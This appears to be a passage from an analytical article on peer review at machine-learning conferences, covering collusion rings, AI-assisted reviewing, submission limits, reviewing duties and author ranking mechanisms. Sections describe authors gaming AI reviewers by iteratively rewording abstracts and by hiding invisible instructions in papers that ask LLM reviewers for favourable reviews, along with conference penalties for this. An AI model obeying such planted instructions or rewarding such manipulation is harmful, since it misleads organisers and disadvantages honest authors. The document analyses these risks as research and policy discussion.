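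(pb − pc − s)/(1 − δ) ≥ pb, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b + s/(pb).

With the paper's values of b = 1, s = 0.02 and p = 0.31, if an LLM helps write the review and the risk of detection is 1%, c is 0.13 and δ must be at least 0.19. If the reviewer writes it by hand, c is 0.45 and δ must be at least 0.51. The researchers set δ at 0.85, so both pacts would last. With the LLM, the pact stops being worthwhile only when p falls below about 3%. All these costs are assumptions, since nobody has measured them.

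In the simulation, a pact between two people raised their papers' chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%. This gain is far smaller than that of the rings in the simulations by Li and colleagues, partly because each author in a pact had only one ally. The gain peaked at 4.8 percentage points in rings of four. In larger rings, members competed with one another for the three reviewing places on each paper.

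Partners also can't see each other's bids, so someone who never receives the promised review doesn't know whether the partner cheated or was unlucky. If bids succeed 31% of the time, partners must tolerate seven failures in a row to keep the risk of dropping an honest partner below 10%. Xing and Brian calculate that cheating becomes worthwhile if partners tolerate more than five. They conclude that randomised assignment would destroy trust between strangers by lowering the success rate of bids to about 31%.

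But a simple dishonest bid also succeeded 31% of the time in their simulation before any randomisation. By the same reasoning, ordinary pacts should already be failing, yet people still advertise for partners. They may be overestimating their chances, or the model may understate how effectively the group chats where they meet punish cheats.

Detection can also end these pacts. In the model, none survive if organisers catch more than about 11% of inflated reviews and impose a penalty worth five such reviews. In a simulated population, the threshold was about 8%, because larger numbers of colluders were easier to detect and interfered with one another.

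### Testing rules before adopting them

Colluders could also adapt in ways that these simulations mostly leave out. In the model by Li and colleagues, an ally always gives the top score, which is easy to notice. Zhou and colleagues told some colluders to be subtle. These colluders gave their partners' papers an average of 6.3 to 6.5, compared with about 7.4 from more aggressive colluders and 4.8 to 4.9 from honest reviewers, so they kept more than half of the advantage while being harder to spot.

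In *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) argue that conferences should simulate this kind of behaviour before they introduce new reviewing rules. They propose a system for software-engineering conferences in which researchers earn credits by reviewing and spend them on submissions. Before trying it at a workshop, they plan to test it against simulated collusion rings and simulated researchers who avoid reviewing, using past OpenReview data to set some of the model's values. Those data can show how many papers people submit and what scores the papers receive, but not how many reviewers would cheat.

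## Can AI tools share the reviewing without being gamed?

AI tools can find many of the mistakes that reviewers look for, quickly and cheaply, so they are useful for advising authors before submission and for giving the human committee an extra review. Using AI scores to accept or reject papers is much riskier, because the scores depend heavily on the model version and authors can often raise them by rewording an abstract.

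### Advice before submission

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) uses Gemini models to look for problems in computer science papers, such as gaps in proofs, weak experiments and unclear writing. STOC, the ACM's Symposium on Theory of Computing, tried it before ICML and NeurIPS did. In September, ICLR (2026) offered it to authors preparing papers for the 2027 conference.

Each author could have one paper checked, and each paper could go through the tool only once. The offer ran from 11 to 18 September, which left a week for revisions before the full-paper deadline. Only the authors saw the feedback. Google promised not to train its models on the papers and to delete them afterwards.

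ICLR's announcement gives survey results from the earlier conferences:

- At STOC, 94% of participants found the feedback helpful and 85% said it had made their paper clearer.
- At ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said PAT had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. Among those with experimental results, 31% said it had led them to run new experiments.
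- At NeurIPS, 54.4% of respondents "reported an improvement in performance", but ICLR doesn't explain what had improved.

These figures probably overstate how useful the tool is. Authors chose whether to use it and whether to answer the survey, and those who got nothing from it had less reason to reply. ICLR doesn't say how many people responded, and Google staff co-wrote the announcement. The ICML answers are the most informative, because saying you spent an hour repairing a proof is more specific than saying you were satisfied.

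### Does polishing help reviewers or hide weak work?

It depends on what the author changes. An author who repairs a proof before submission saves several reviewers from having to find the gap or, worse, missing it. If everyone improves their papers and the acceptance rate stays the same, the average author's chances don't change, but the conference publishes fewer mistakes.

Better presentation can also remove useful warning signs. Shah found placeholders and notes about invented results in ICLR 2027 submissions, and readers could see at once from these that something was wrong. If an author uses AI feedback to remove them without doing the missing work, the paper becomes harder to reject quickly. The surveys don't measure how often this happens, because they asked authors about the tool, not reviewers about the resulting papers.

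The limit of one run per paper stops authors from using PAT to test draft after draft until the criticism disappears, but they can still do this with a commercial model. ICLR justifies the programme as a way to give every author access to a capable tool, including those who couldn't otherwise afford one.

### An extra review at AAAI-26

AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review for its 2026 conference one clearly labelled AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and its results. The system used OpenAI's GPT-5 to examine each paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

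The whole batch took less than a day. It cost under $1 per paper, or less than $23,000 in total, and OpenAI donated credits to cover it.

AAAI reviewed papers in two phases. In the first, papers received an AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The AI review contained no score or recommendation and didn't replace a human reviewer, but senior committee members could read it when deciding which papers should continue. Authors could reply only in the second phase, when papers received more human reviews. Authors whose papers were rejected in the first phase therefore had no chance to correct mistakes in their reviews, including the AI one.

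Authors and committee members then rated individual reviews by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The table shows the average difference on eight of the nine criteria, where a positive number favours the AI reviews.

| Criterion | Advantage of AI reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent hadn't considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting better presentation | +0.54 |
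| Suggesting better research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Keeping minor issues in proportion | −0.38 |

The 5,834 responses came from volunteers who knew which reviews were AI-generated. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, which could distort the averages. But authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, so this imbalance can't explain the whole result. Authors may also have resented the AI reviews less because those reviews didn't include a score.

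About 47% of committee members said the AI reviews had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, while 49% said they had missed points a human would probably have caught. The most common written complaint was that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly. Only 13.8% said the extra review had changed their view of the paper, so authors have little reason to game it.

### Can AI reviewers find real errors?

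Biswas and colleagues also had an LLM plant 783 errors in published papers, one at a time. The AAAI system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for the same kind of model given a single simple instruction. It did best on correctness errors (76%) and worst on significance errors (45%). The researchers used another LLM to judge whether each review had identified the error, and they didn't count false alarms.

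Human reviewers may well do worse. In the experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, only one of 79 human reviews noticed a planted flaw, though the errors were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Other models are much less reliable. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles from journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*. The four models tested found between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws. Both tests suggest that AI reviews are worth having as an additional check, but that an AI review that finds no flaws isn't good evidence that a paper is sound.

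King and Worthington (2026) report in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews were better, on every measure they could construct, than reviews by well-paid experts that journal editors and authors had judged unusually good. Dolan (2026) says in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that both an AI judge and former journal editors preferred the AI reviews in most cases.

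The editors' verdict is more convincing because an AI judge may be biased toward AI prose. King and Worthington also mention two earlier studies with conflicting results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 papers at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know who had written the reviews rated the AI ones higher on five of seven criteria. All these comparisons measure how useful the comments on journal articles were, not whether an AI can choose the best quarter of 20,000 conference papers.

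### Does an AI give the same score twice?

*56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that in October 2026, researchers at the University of Auckland tested AI models as reviewers by having each one review 200 ICLR papers ten times. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%.

Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding standard. A model that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time on every paper would do so ten times in a row for only about 57% of papers (0.945¹⁰). The scores also stayed within one point for at least 91.5% of papers. A one-point change matters most for borderline papers, because it can move them across the acceptance threshold.

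Switching to another model has a far larger effect. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers judged the same 150 papers. Four of them rated 80% to 99% of the papers a weak accept or better, while the other two gave 7% to 17% of the papers that rating.

Even switching to a new version of the same model can reverse most verdicts. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had older and newer models review randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions. The conference rates papers from 1 to 4, and ratings of 3 and 4 favour acceptance.

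| Reviewer | Papers or reviews | Share rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026) | 183 papers | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, September 2026) | The same 183 papers | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 60 papers | 68% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | The same 60 papers | 15% |
| Human reviewers, whole conference | 125,031 reviews | 24% |

The newer version moved no papers from rejection to acceptance in either comparison. When Guo repeated the reviews of a smaller set of about 24 papers with the same version, between one and five crossed the acceptance threshold.

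When told to favour about 30% of papers, Opus 4.6 favoured 92% and Opus 5.5 favoured 12%. Much of the difference between them came from the content of the criticism. After Guo rewrote the reviews in neutral language, those by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model found that the papers supported most of the weaknesses in both sets, so the newer version was mainly more exhaustive.

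GPT-5, the model behind the AAAI reviews, was instead too lenient. Verma had six OpenAI models review 137 papers from a 2017 language conference that had accepted less than 25% of its submissions. GPT-5 and one other model accepted about two thirds of the papers, and the other four accepted nearly all of them. AAAI's decision to leave out scores therefore looks sensible.

### Are the rankings better than the scores?

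A conference with a roughly fixed acceptance rate mainly needs to rank its submissions, so a model that is consistently too harsh could still be useful. Guo asked the models to estimate each paper's percentile among all submissions. On 57 papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 correlated at 0.73, even though the two models disagreed sharply about how many papers to accept.

The rankings also agreed with human reviewers at least as well as another human did. For 99 papers, Guo averaged the ratings of two human reviewers. That average had a correlation of 0.23 with a third reviewer's rating and 0.44 with Opus 5.5's. Two OpenAI models also did better than the third reviewer on a larger set, but the samples were small and chance could explain most of these differences. ICLR decisions, due on 16 December 2026, will test the rankings further.

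The models were poor at identifying exceptional work. Guo tested them on papers that had won awards at major conferences, leaving out any that a model recognised. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 16 of 20 papers a rating of 1 or 2, which would count against acceptance. It gave a 2 to both strong and weak papers.

AI reviewers can also undermine anonymity by recognising papers. When Guo showed Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 papers from ICLR 2026, it recognised 28 and was right all 27 times it named a first author. It recognised only two of 30 new submissions, so the problem mostly affects papers resubmitted after a public rejection. This could still make reviews less fair, because *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers favoured prestigious institutions.

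### Raising a score by rewording the abstract

*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether authors could get a more favorable AI review without improving the research. The researchers had an LLM repeatedly reword a paper's abstract, kept the versions that an AI reviewer rated more highly, and left the rest of the paper unchanged.

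They used 40 papers rejected from ICLR 2025, 40 rejected from a conference for AI-generated research, and 20 published in *Nature Communications*. The AI reviewers were two small models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Each reviewed every paper eight times before and after the rewording. They counted an attempt as successful if the average rating rose by more than chance would easily explain (p < 0.05).

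For the rejected conference papers, the best of three rewording strategies succeeded about 38% of the time. With three tries at the threshold for success, luck alone could produce a success rate of up to about 14%, so most of the effect is probably real. Successful rewording raised the rating by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT.

Papers that the AI had clearly rejected were the easiest to improve, with a success rate above 50%. Rewording succeeded for only 20% of the journal articles with Gemini and 5% with GPT, and the GPT rate is no better than chance.

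The abstracts also worked on other models and with other reviewing instructions, though less often, so an author would not need to know exactly which system a conference uses. The process took about five minutes and $1 per paper. In one case, spending about 17 times as much raised the rating by roughly another point, so wealthier groups would have an advantage.

One strategy was to exaggerate the paper's contribution, which an expert might notice and mark down. The most effective strategy was to write a new abstract that was supposed to stay faithful to the paper. The new abstracts weren't easier to read by the researchers' measure, but the AI reviewers still gave the unchanged research higher marks for soundness.

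Newer models may be harder to influence. Wang and colleagues found that AI reviewers penalised cautious writing, but Guo saw almost no such effect in three recent models. When Guo deleted the statements of limitations from 21 papers, the papers' percentiles fell by a little over one point on average, so admitting limitations brought essentially no penalty. But Guo tested only that one change and didn't search for the wording each model would score highest.

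### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Some authors have used the cruder method of hiding messages in their papers to influence AI reviewers, according to a July 2025 *Nature* report cited by Li, Zhang and colleagues. These messages asked for a favourable review. ICML's organisers later hid instructions in papers in a similar way to catch reviewers who broke the ban on LLMs.

According to Li, Zhang and colleagues, several conferences now treat these messages as serious misconduct:

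- CVPR 2026 classed them as collusion and an ethics violation, which could lead to desk rejection.
- ICLR 2026 also classed them as collusion.
- ICML 2026 allowed penalties to extend to an author's other submissions and to those of co-authors.

ICLR's policy holds both the author and the reviewer responsible when a hidden message in a paper affects an LLM-assisted review. This addresses the objection an author might make that the message only affects reviewers who give the paper to an LLM, often against the rules.

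Hidden messages are fairly easy to police because organisers can search files for text that readers can't see, and there is no innocent reason to include an instruction to praise the paper. Rewording is much harder to forbid. Authors routinely revise their abstracts, many now with an LLM, and nobody can tell from the finished text whether the aim was to inform readers or to get a better review from a particular model.

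### Random errors and shared ones

The case for AI reviewing rests partly on how unreliable human review is. A second NeurIPS committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. In Guo's analysis of 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, one reviewer's rating correlated at only 0.20 with the average of the other two. Human reviewers are also in short supply, while AAAI's AI system produced nearly 23,000 reviews in a day. If AI rankings are at least as informative as one more human opinion, refusing to use them has a downside too.

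Authors can't plan around human reviewers' random errors because they don't know who will review their paper or what that person will dislike, so the main way to exploit the randomness is to submit more often. If every paper goes to the same model, authors can learn its preferences in advance. Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that authors will quickly start optimising for any new measure.

Adding more models helps less than adding independent reviewers would. If each reviewer's error has variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error in the average of n reviews has variance

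σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With eight independent reviewers, the variance falls to 12.5% of a single review's. If the reviews instead have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to about 56%, and adding more reviewers can't bring it below 50%.

AI models appear to share blind spots. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes Yuxiang Wei and colleagues' study of 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Eight models from different families together missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers identified. As a panel, the models agreed with human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ones.

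The researchers also had nine AI systems make the final decision. All nine contradicted the conference on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read human reviews. The conference may have been wrong in some of these cases, but the nine systems may also have all made the same mistake, and their agreement would look like strong evidence to an area chair.

Conferences that want to use AI scores have to decide when to reveal which model they use. Guo recommends that they stick to one version of a model, publish which one it is and check its thresholds against current human decisions. This would make the scores more consistent and easier to scrutinise, but announcing the version before the deadline would let authors practise on the same model that will score their papers. Conferences could name it after the decisions instead, which would make gaming harder but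 not impossible, since abstracts tuned to one model often score better with others too.

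## Do submission limits, early rejection and compulsory reviewing reduce the load?

Submission limits reduce the load only slightly at the largest conferences, because few authors submit enough papers to exceed them. Compulsory reviewing does more, since it can supply most of the reviews a conference needs, but some people do it carelessly. Early rejection could also save a lot of work, although at ICLR 2026 it usually came after reviewers had written most of their reviews.

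### How many papers can ICLR's limits remove?

For 2027, ICLR limited each author to 20 papers, at most one of which could lack a qualified reviewer among its authors. Under ICLR's author guidelines, one accepted paper at any of about two dozen conferences and journals makes someone qualified.

The chairs set the limit at 20 papers per person because students in large groups can't always control which papers their supervisor joins. They stress that 20 isn't a reasonable number for one person.

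A limit of 20 papers per author would have affected fewer than 0.2% of ICLR 2026 authors. Xing and Brian applied the new rules to that year's public records and found 101 authors over the limit, including one with 54 papers. These authors' names appeared 721 more times than the limit would have allowed. Even if each extra appearance was on a different paper, removing all those papers would have cut submissions by only 3.6%. The real cut would be smaller, because an author can take their name off a paper and let the co-authors submit it.

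The one-paper limit affects more people. About 20% of ICLR 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee, and ICLR says about 40% of these had an author with several such papers, which is about 8% of all submissions. Each author could still keep one paper, so the limit would have removed about 4% of submissions if the papers came in pairs.

Even this may be too high. The chairs counted papers whose authors weren't on the final committee, but the rule exempts any paper with an author who is qualified to review. Xing and Brian found that only 8.7% of papers had no qualified author. If 40% of those also came in pairs, the limit would have removed less than 2% of all papers. However, the chairs expected many more such papers in 2027, in which case the limit would remove more.

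The number of reviewed papers rose by 115% in 2027, to 40,458, despite both limits. The limits may still have reduced submissions, since nobody knows how many papers authors would have submitted without them. But if the limits removed 8% of papers, there would otherwise have been about 44,000, so most of the growth happened despite them. Authors could also send their surplus papers to another conference.

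### Borrowing a qualified author

The one-paper limit gives newcomers a reason to offer gift authorship (listing someone who didn't contribute). With a qualified co-author, a newcomer can submit up to 20 papers instead of one. Xing and Brian calculate that a newcomer with enough papers benefits from this unless the lead author loses at least 95% of the credit by sharing it.

Someone with only two papers can gain too. In a common model of how researchers divide credit, the lead author of a two-author paper gets two thirds, so leading two such papers gives 1.33 units of credit, compared with one unit for a solo paper.

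The chairs acknowledge this incentive, are looking for such arrangements, and have asked people to report them. The 20-paper limit also restricts how many papers one person can lend their name to. That person must also review, but the number of reviews doesn't increase after the third paper, so somebody could lend their name to 20 papers and have to write only six reviews.

At ICLR 2026, before the rule existed, nobody was the only qualified author on more than six papers. ICLR reveals who wrote every submission after making its decisions, so researchers can soon check whether that maximum has risen sharply.

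Xing and Brian suggest letting any team submit up to 20 papers and using a co-author's qualification only to assign reviewing duties. Newcomers would no longer need to borrow a qualified co-author's name, but they could again submit many weak papers, which the chairs were trying to prevent.

### Who loses out under the limits?

The chairs say researchers feel strongly about the limits, both for and against. They admit that the rules may hurt established scientists from other fields who have never published at a listed venue, and junior researchers with several good papers that earlier conferences rejected after poor reviews. The test of experience is crude, since it counts a minor contribution to one listed paper but ignores a career in statistics journals. ICML 2026 asked for more evidence of competence, requiring reviewers to have been a primary author of at least two papers in related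 venues and to have the research experience of a second-year graduate student.

ICLR warned authors who were over the limits at the abstract stage, giving them a week to choose which papers to drop before it rejected the excess at random. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) proposes using optimisation instead of random selection. For example, if two authors each have 21 papers and share one of them, rejecting the shared paper brings both within the limit, while a random choice would usually reject two papers. On 11 years of ICLR data, optimisation avoided up to 19% of unnecessary desk rejections.

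Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, objects that under fixed limits, optimisation can't help a student whose only paper is co-authored by a supervisor with too many other submissions. He also cites the European Research Council, which announced tighter restrictions on resubmitting grant applications in 2026, then partly reversed them after a backlash from researchers.

### Charging less for shared papers

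Under a fixed limit, each paper uses one unit of every co-author's allowance. A paper with five authors therefore uses five units, although it takes no more reviewing than a single-author paper. Shah proposes a harmonic quota, under which a paper with more authors uses less of each author's allowance.

The organisers choose N₁, the number of papers someone may submit if they always write alone, and N∞, a ceiling that nobody can exceed however many co-authors they have. Each author starts with a budget of N₁. A paper with a authors costs each of them

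f(a) = N₁/N∞ + (1 − N₁/N∞)/H_a, where H_a = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/a.

For example, with N₁ = 2 and N∞ = 20, a solo paper counts as 1 toward its author's limit. A five-author paper has H₅ = 2.283, so it counts as 0.1 + 0.9/2.283, or about 0.49, toward each author's limit. Each author could submit four such papers.

The formula comes from the same credit model as the two-thirds share above, in which the lead author of a paper with *a* authors receives 1/H_a of the credit. The charge must not fall faster than this share as *a* grows, or authors could gain by adding names. Each listed author is also charged the constant N₁/N∞ in full, because everyone listed benefits from the submission.

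TMLR, the machine-learning journal, now uses a more generous version. Its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* allow someone to submit two solo papers or nine papers with nine authors each per year, and reviewers and editors may submit twice as many. Desk-rejected papers also count against the budget. The table compares the rules for someone with a budget of 2 whose papers all have the same number of authors. The TMLR figures for two and five authors are calculated from Shah's formula.

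| Authors on each paper | Fixed limit | Shah's example | TMLR | Cost split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 18 |

Shah proves that under the basic rule, a lead author can't earn more total credit by adding names than by writing alone. Authors in other positions can gain at most one paper's worth of credit, and only because nobody can submit a fraction of a paper.

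TMLR's version loses this guarantee because adding authors reduces the quota each one uses on a paper faster than it reduces the credit. The lead author of nine nine-author papers earns 9/2.83, or about 3.2 units of credit, compared with 2 for two solo papers. However, the eight added authors must use their quotas too. Nine people could submit 18 solo papers between them, but only nine papers if they all signed every one. Adding names therefore works best with people who weren't going to submit anything. TMLR threatens lifetime bans for anyone who creates duplicate accounts to get round the quota.

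Two authors can't fit more papers into their budgets by adding each other as coauthors. In Shah's example, two solo papers use 2 units in total. If both authors sign both papers, each of the four authorships uses 0.7 units, for a total of 2.8.

The proof doesn't cover splitting one paper into several. Each extra paper uses up more of the authors' quota, which deters people close to their limit, but a team of five at TMLR could still replace one thorough paper with six less substantial ones. ICLR's limit of 20 hardly discourages splitting because so few authors get close to it. TMLR does not appear to have published figures on whether its quota has reduced submissions.

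### Does compulsory reviewing supply enough reviews?

ICLR 2027 required anyone on three or more papers to review at least six. If a paper had any qualified authors, at least one of them also had to register to review at least three papers. Xing and Brian found that if these rules had applied to ICLR 2026 and everyone had done the minimum, they would have produced 63,879 reviews, or 84% of the number actually written, and volunteers would have had to write the rest.

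The duties are unevenly spread. Papers had 3.8 reviews and 5.7 authors on average, so each author's share was about 0.67 reviews per paper. Someone with one paper who registers as its reviewer owes three reviews, about 4.5 times their share. Someone with 20 papers owes six, the same as someone with three papers and less than half of their share of 13.5.

Authors with at least three papers would, as a group, still have owed about 24,000 more reviews than their papers needed. The shortfall in reviews comes from the 81% of authors who owe nothing, most of whom have only one or two papers.

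Xing and Brian would instead have qualified authors review in proportion to their submissions. Someone with one paper would write one review and someone with 20 would write 18, and the scheme would cover the whole reviewing load. This seems fairer, but a person with 18 reviews due within weeks would be tempted to rush them or leave them to an LLM.

They also predict that few authors will submit exactly three papers under the current rule, because the third requires them to write six reviews. ICLR's author lists will show whether this prediction is correct too.

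ICLR 2027's early-November data contained 125,031 reviews, about 64% more than ICLR 2026 reported. The new duties may have helped increase the number of reviews, but the number of reviewed papers more than doubled, so each had about three reviews instead of four.

ICML 2026 had similar rules, and anyone with four or more papers had to review. Every paper also had to name a qualified reviewer, unless exempt. ICML filtered out people who weren't qualified but didn't penalise papers that had named them in good faith. An author could therefore name an inexperienced colleague and hope to contribute no reviews, although the chairs reserved the right to lower the standard and make the colleague review.

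ACL Rolling Review (ARR) increased its reviewing duties for May 2026 only after authors had submitted, so the change could add reviews but couldn't discourage anyone from submitting. ARR apologised for the late notice in its letter. Many authors had used a form to request a light load, but the form covered only voluntary reviewing. The organisers had also considered giving every qualified author the same load. The association behind ARR is now considering submission limits for the first time.

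### Careless reviews

Organisers can require people to submit reviews, but they can't easily tell how carefully those reviewers read the papers. ICLR 2027 released its reviews in November, and authors soon complained. 机器之心's *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026) collects several of their posts. A reviewer had asked one author to explain what a standard deviation was. Another author posted three reviews, two of which were almost identical, while the third began with a chatbot's "Certainly!".

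These posts are poor evidence of how common bad reviews are, and they don't show whether the reviewers were volunteers. The request about the standard deviation might have been reasonable, since the author didn't show the whole review. Another reviewer admitted to lacking the expertise to judge a paper, and its author appreciated the honesty and blamed the assignment process.

ICLR can reject all of a reviewer's own submissions, or restrict future ones, if their reviews are poor or fabricated. Reviewers who use an LLM for any part of a review must also submit their own original assessment and a full record of their exchanges with the LLM. This makes careless copying riskier, but a determined reviewer could have a second LLM write the "original" assessment.

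### Punishing innocent co-authors

ICLR may desk-reject every paper by an author who doesn't finish their reviews, even if the co-authors did everything asked of them. In the 2026 data, Xing and Brian found 899 papers whose only qualified author was on at least three submissions. The co-authors can't check whether this person is doing the reviews, and can't change the author list after the deadline.

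Suppose someone with five papers has a 5% chance of not finishing their reviews, and all five papers are rejected if they don't. On average, the penalty rejects 0.25 papers, the same as if each paper had its own reviewer with a 5% chance of failing. But because the papers are all rejected together, one person's illness or negligence could get a small group's whole year of work rejected. Xing and Brian suggest reducing that person's submission limit at the next conference instead. This would spare co-authors, but it would do little to deter someone who doesn't plan to submit again.

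ICML 2026 went further for serious abuse, such as collusion, hidden instructions to AI reviewers, low-quality AI-generated papers and splitting one piece of work into several thin papers. Agarwal and colleagues warned that the organisers might reject all submissions by every author of an offending paper, including authors who knew nothing about the abuse. If the paper had five authors, each with two other submissions, up to ten more papers could be rejected. If each of those had four other authors, up to 40 uninvolved people could lose a submission.

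The chairs justify this by pointing to the responsibility of group leaders, whom they urge to work closely with all their co-authors. The threat may well make leaders read papers more carefully. But it also gives a co-author who discovers a breach after submission a strong reason to keep quiet. Conferences could reduce that problem by sparing people who report a breach promptly.

### A fee for prolific authors

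IJCAI, a general AI conference that met jointly with its European counterpart ECAI in 2026, charged a fee instead of setting a submission limit. According to IJCAI-ECAI's *Primary Paper Initiative*, a paper cost $100 to submit if any of its authors was also on another submission. The conference used the proceeds to reward reviewers.

At IJCAI 2026, papers exempt from the fee made up 40% of submissions, up from 25% in earlier years, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a report by the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网. No corresponding author had more than four papers accepted, though having eight or more had not been unusual before. Both changes suggest that authors responded to the fee. But the higher share of exempt papers doesn't show that authors wrote fewer papers, and the China Computer Federation also downgraded IJCAI from A to B, which may have affected who submitted.

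Authors could also avoid the fee by removing names from papers. If three students each submit one paper with their supervisor as co-author, the group pays $300, but it pays nothing if the supervisor's name stays on only one of them. So some of the increase in exempt papers may reflect shorter author lists.

The fee would make flooding a conference much more expensive, since submitting 4,000 filler papers under one name would cost $400,000. Attackers could still avoid it by inventing a separate author for each paper. A charge of $100 is trivial for a large company but a real expense for a student without funding, although students usually avoid it if they submit only one paper and their co-authors submit no others.

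### Rejecting papers earlier

ICLR desk-rejected about a quarter of the 2026 papers that had no author on the committee. A quarter would be about 976 papers, more than the 779 desk rejections reported for the whole conference, so the chairs must have rounded their figures or counted differently. The rest of the papers with no author on the committee were accepted at about half the usual rate, but rejecting them all because of their author lists would have thrown out many good papers.

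Desk rejection saved little reviewing that year. Xing and Brian found that desk-rejected papers had received an average of 2.9 reviews, about one fewer than other papers. If ICLR had rejected all 779 of these papers before review, it would have saved roughly 2,300 more reviews, or 3% of the total. Withdrawn papers had received an average of 3.8 reviews, so withdrawals saved even less.

AAAI-26 reviewed papers in two phases and rejected some after the first. If every paper gets two reviews and those that pass the first phase get two more, the average number of reviews per paper is 4 − 2x, where x is the share rejected in the first phase. Rejecting half the papers early would save a quarter of the reviews compared with giving every paper four.

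Early rejection may remove a good paper because its first two reviewers both dislike it. Suppose each reviewer independently supports a good paper 60% of the time, and a paper needs support from at least two of four reviewers. The first two would both reject it 16% of the time, but most of those papers would have failed after four reviews anyway. Early rejection changes the outcome only if the next two reviewers would both have supported the paper, which happens for about 6% of good papers (0.4² × 0.6²).

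A biased reviewer has more influence in the first phase, because a hostile review is then one of only two human reviews, and AAAI didn't let authors reply at that stage. Conferences could ask for a third review whenever the first two disagree sharply. Authors rejected early can also resubmit to another conference sooner, so some of the reviewing work saved at the first conference moves to the next.

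IJCAI-ECAI's *Call for PC Members* describes a similar two-phase process for 2026, with about six reviews per person across both phases. Spreading out the reviews gives reviewers more time but may not reduce the total number.

Conferences could also let area chairs reject clearly unsuitable papers before assigning reviewers, as TMLR's editors already can. ICML 2026 had about 14 papers per area chair, so a chair spending 15 minutes on each would have needed about three and a half hours. Rejecting a fifth of all papers at that point would have saved nearly 19,000 reviews, far more than ICLR's limits could have.

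An area chair who makes quick decisions alone could reject a rival's paper or let a friend's through, and authors would probably polish the abstract and first page even more. Requiring a second chair to agree to each rejection would make abuse harder and still take much less time than four full reviews. Chairs would also need to limit early rejection to obvious defects, because a 15-minute reading is unlikely to settle borderline cases.

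## Would rewarding reviewers, or asking authors to rank their papers, give better decisions?

Authors know something about which of their own papers are best, and conferences can fairly safely use authors' rankings to decide which papers need a second look. If the rankings directly affect acceptance, authors have much more reason to game them. The case for rewarding reviewers is weaker. Payment makes people somewhat more likely to finish a review, but a controlled trial found no improvement in review quality.

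### How does a ranking change the scores?

If a conference asked authors to score their own papers, many would exaggerate. The statistician Weijie Su proposed asking people with several submissions only to put them in order. In the isotonic mechanism, which Su (2021), in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers*, introduced, the conference replaces the raw review scores with the closest scores that respect the author's ranking. If the papers are numbered in the author's order, y is a raw score and r an adjusted one, the software chooses the adjusted scores that

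minimise (y₁ − r₁)² + … + (yₙ − rₙ)², with r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ … ≥ rₙ.

For example, suppose an author's first, second and third choices receive scores of 5, 7 and 4. The second choice scored higher than the first, which contradicts the author's ranking, so the software gives both papers their average, 6. The third paper keeps its 4 because that is already the lowest score. If it had scored 6.5, it would have been above the other two papers' adjusted score of 6, so the software would have given all three papers their average of about 6.2.

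### When does honest ranking pay?

Su proves that an honest ranking gives the author the highest expected payoff under three conditions:

- The author knows the true order of the papers.
- Reviewers' errors follow the same pattern for all of the papers, so the author can't predict which one will be overrated.
- The author's payoff is a sum over the papers, and is convex in each score, which means that every extra point is worth at least as much as the one before.

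The mechanism redistributes an author's scores across their papers without changing the total. An honest ranking tends to keep the scores further apart, which raises the author's payoff if it is convex. Suppose two papers deserve an 8 and a 5, and reviewers score them accurately. An honest ranking leaves the scores alone, while the reverse ranking gives both papers 6.5. If the payoff is the sum of the squared scores, the author gets 89 for the honest ranking and 84.5 for the reverse.

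A sharp acceptance threshold reverses this result. If the conference accepts every paper that scores at least 6 and the author cares only about the number of acceptances, the author can get both papers accepted by lying about their ranking, instead of just one by being honest. The payoff is no longer convex, because it jumps at 6 and then stays flat. The better paper has two points more than it needs, so the author gains from a false ranking that shifts some of them to the weaker paper.

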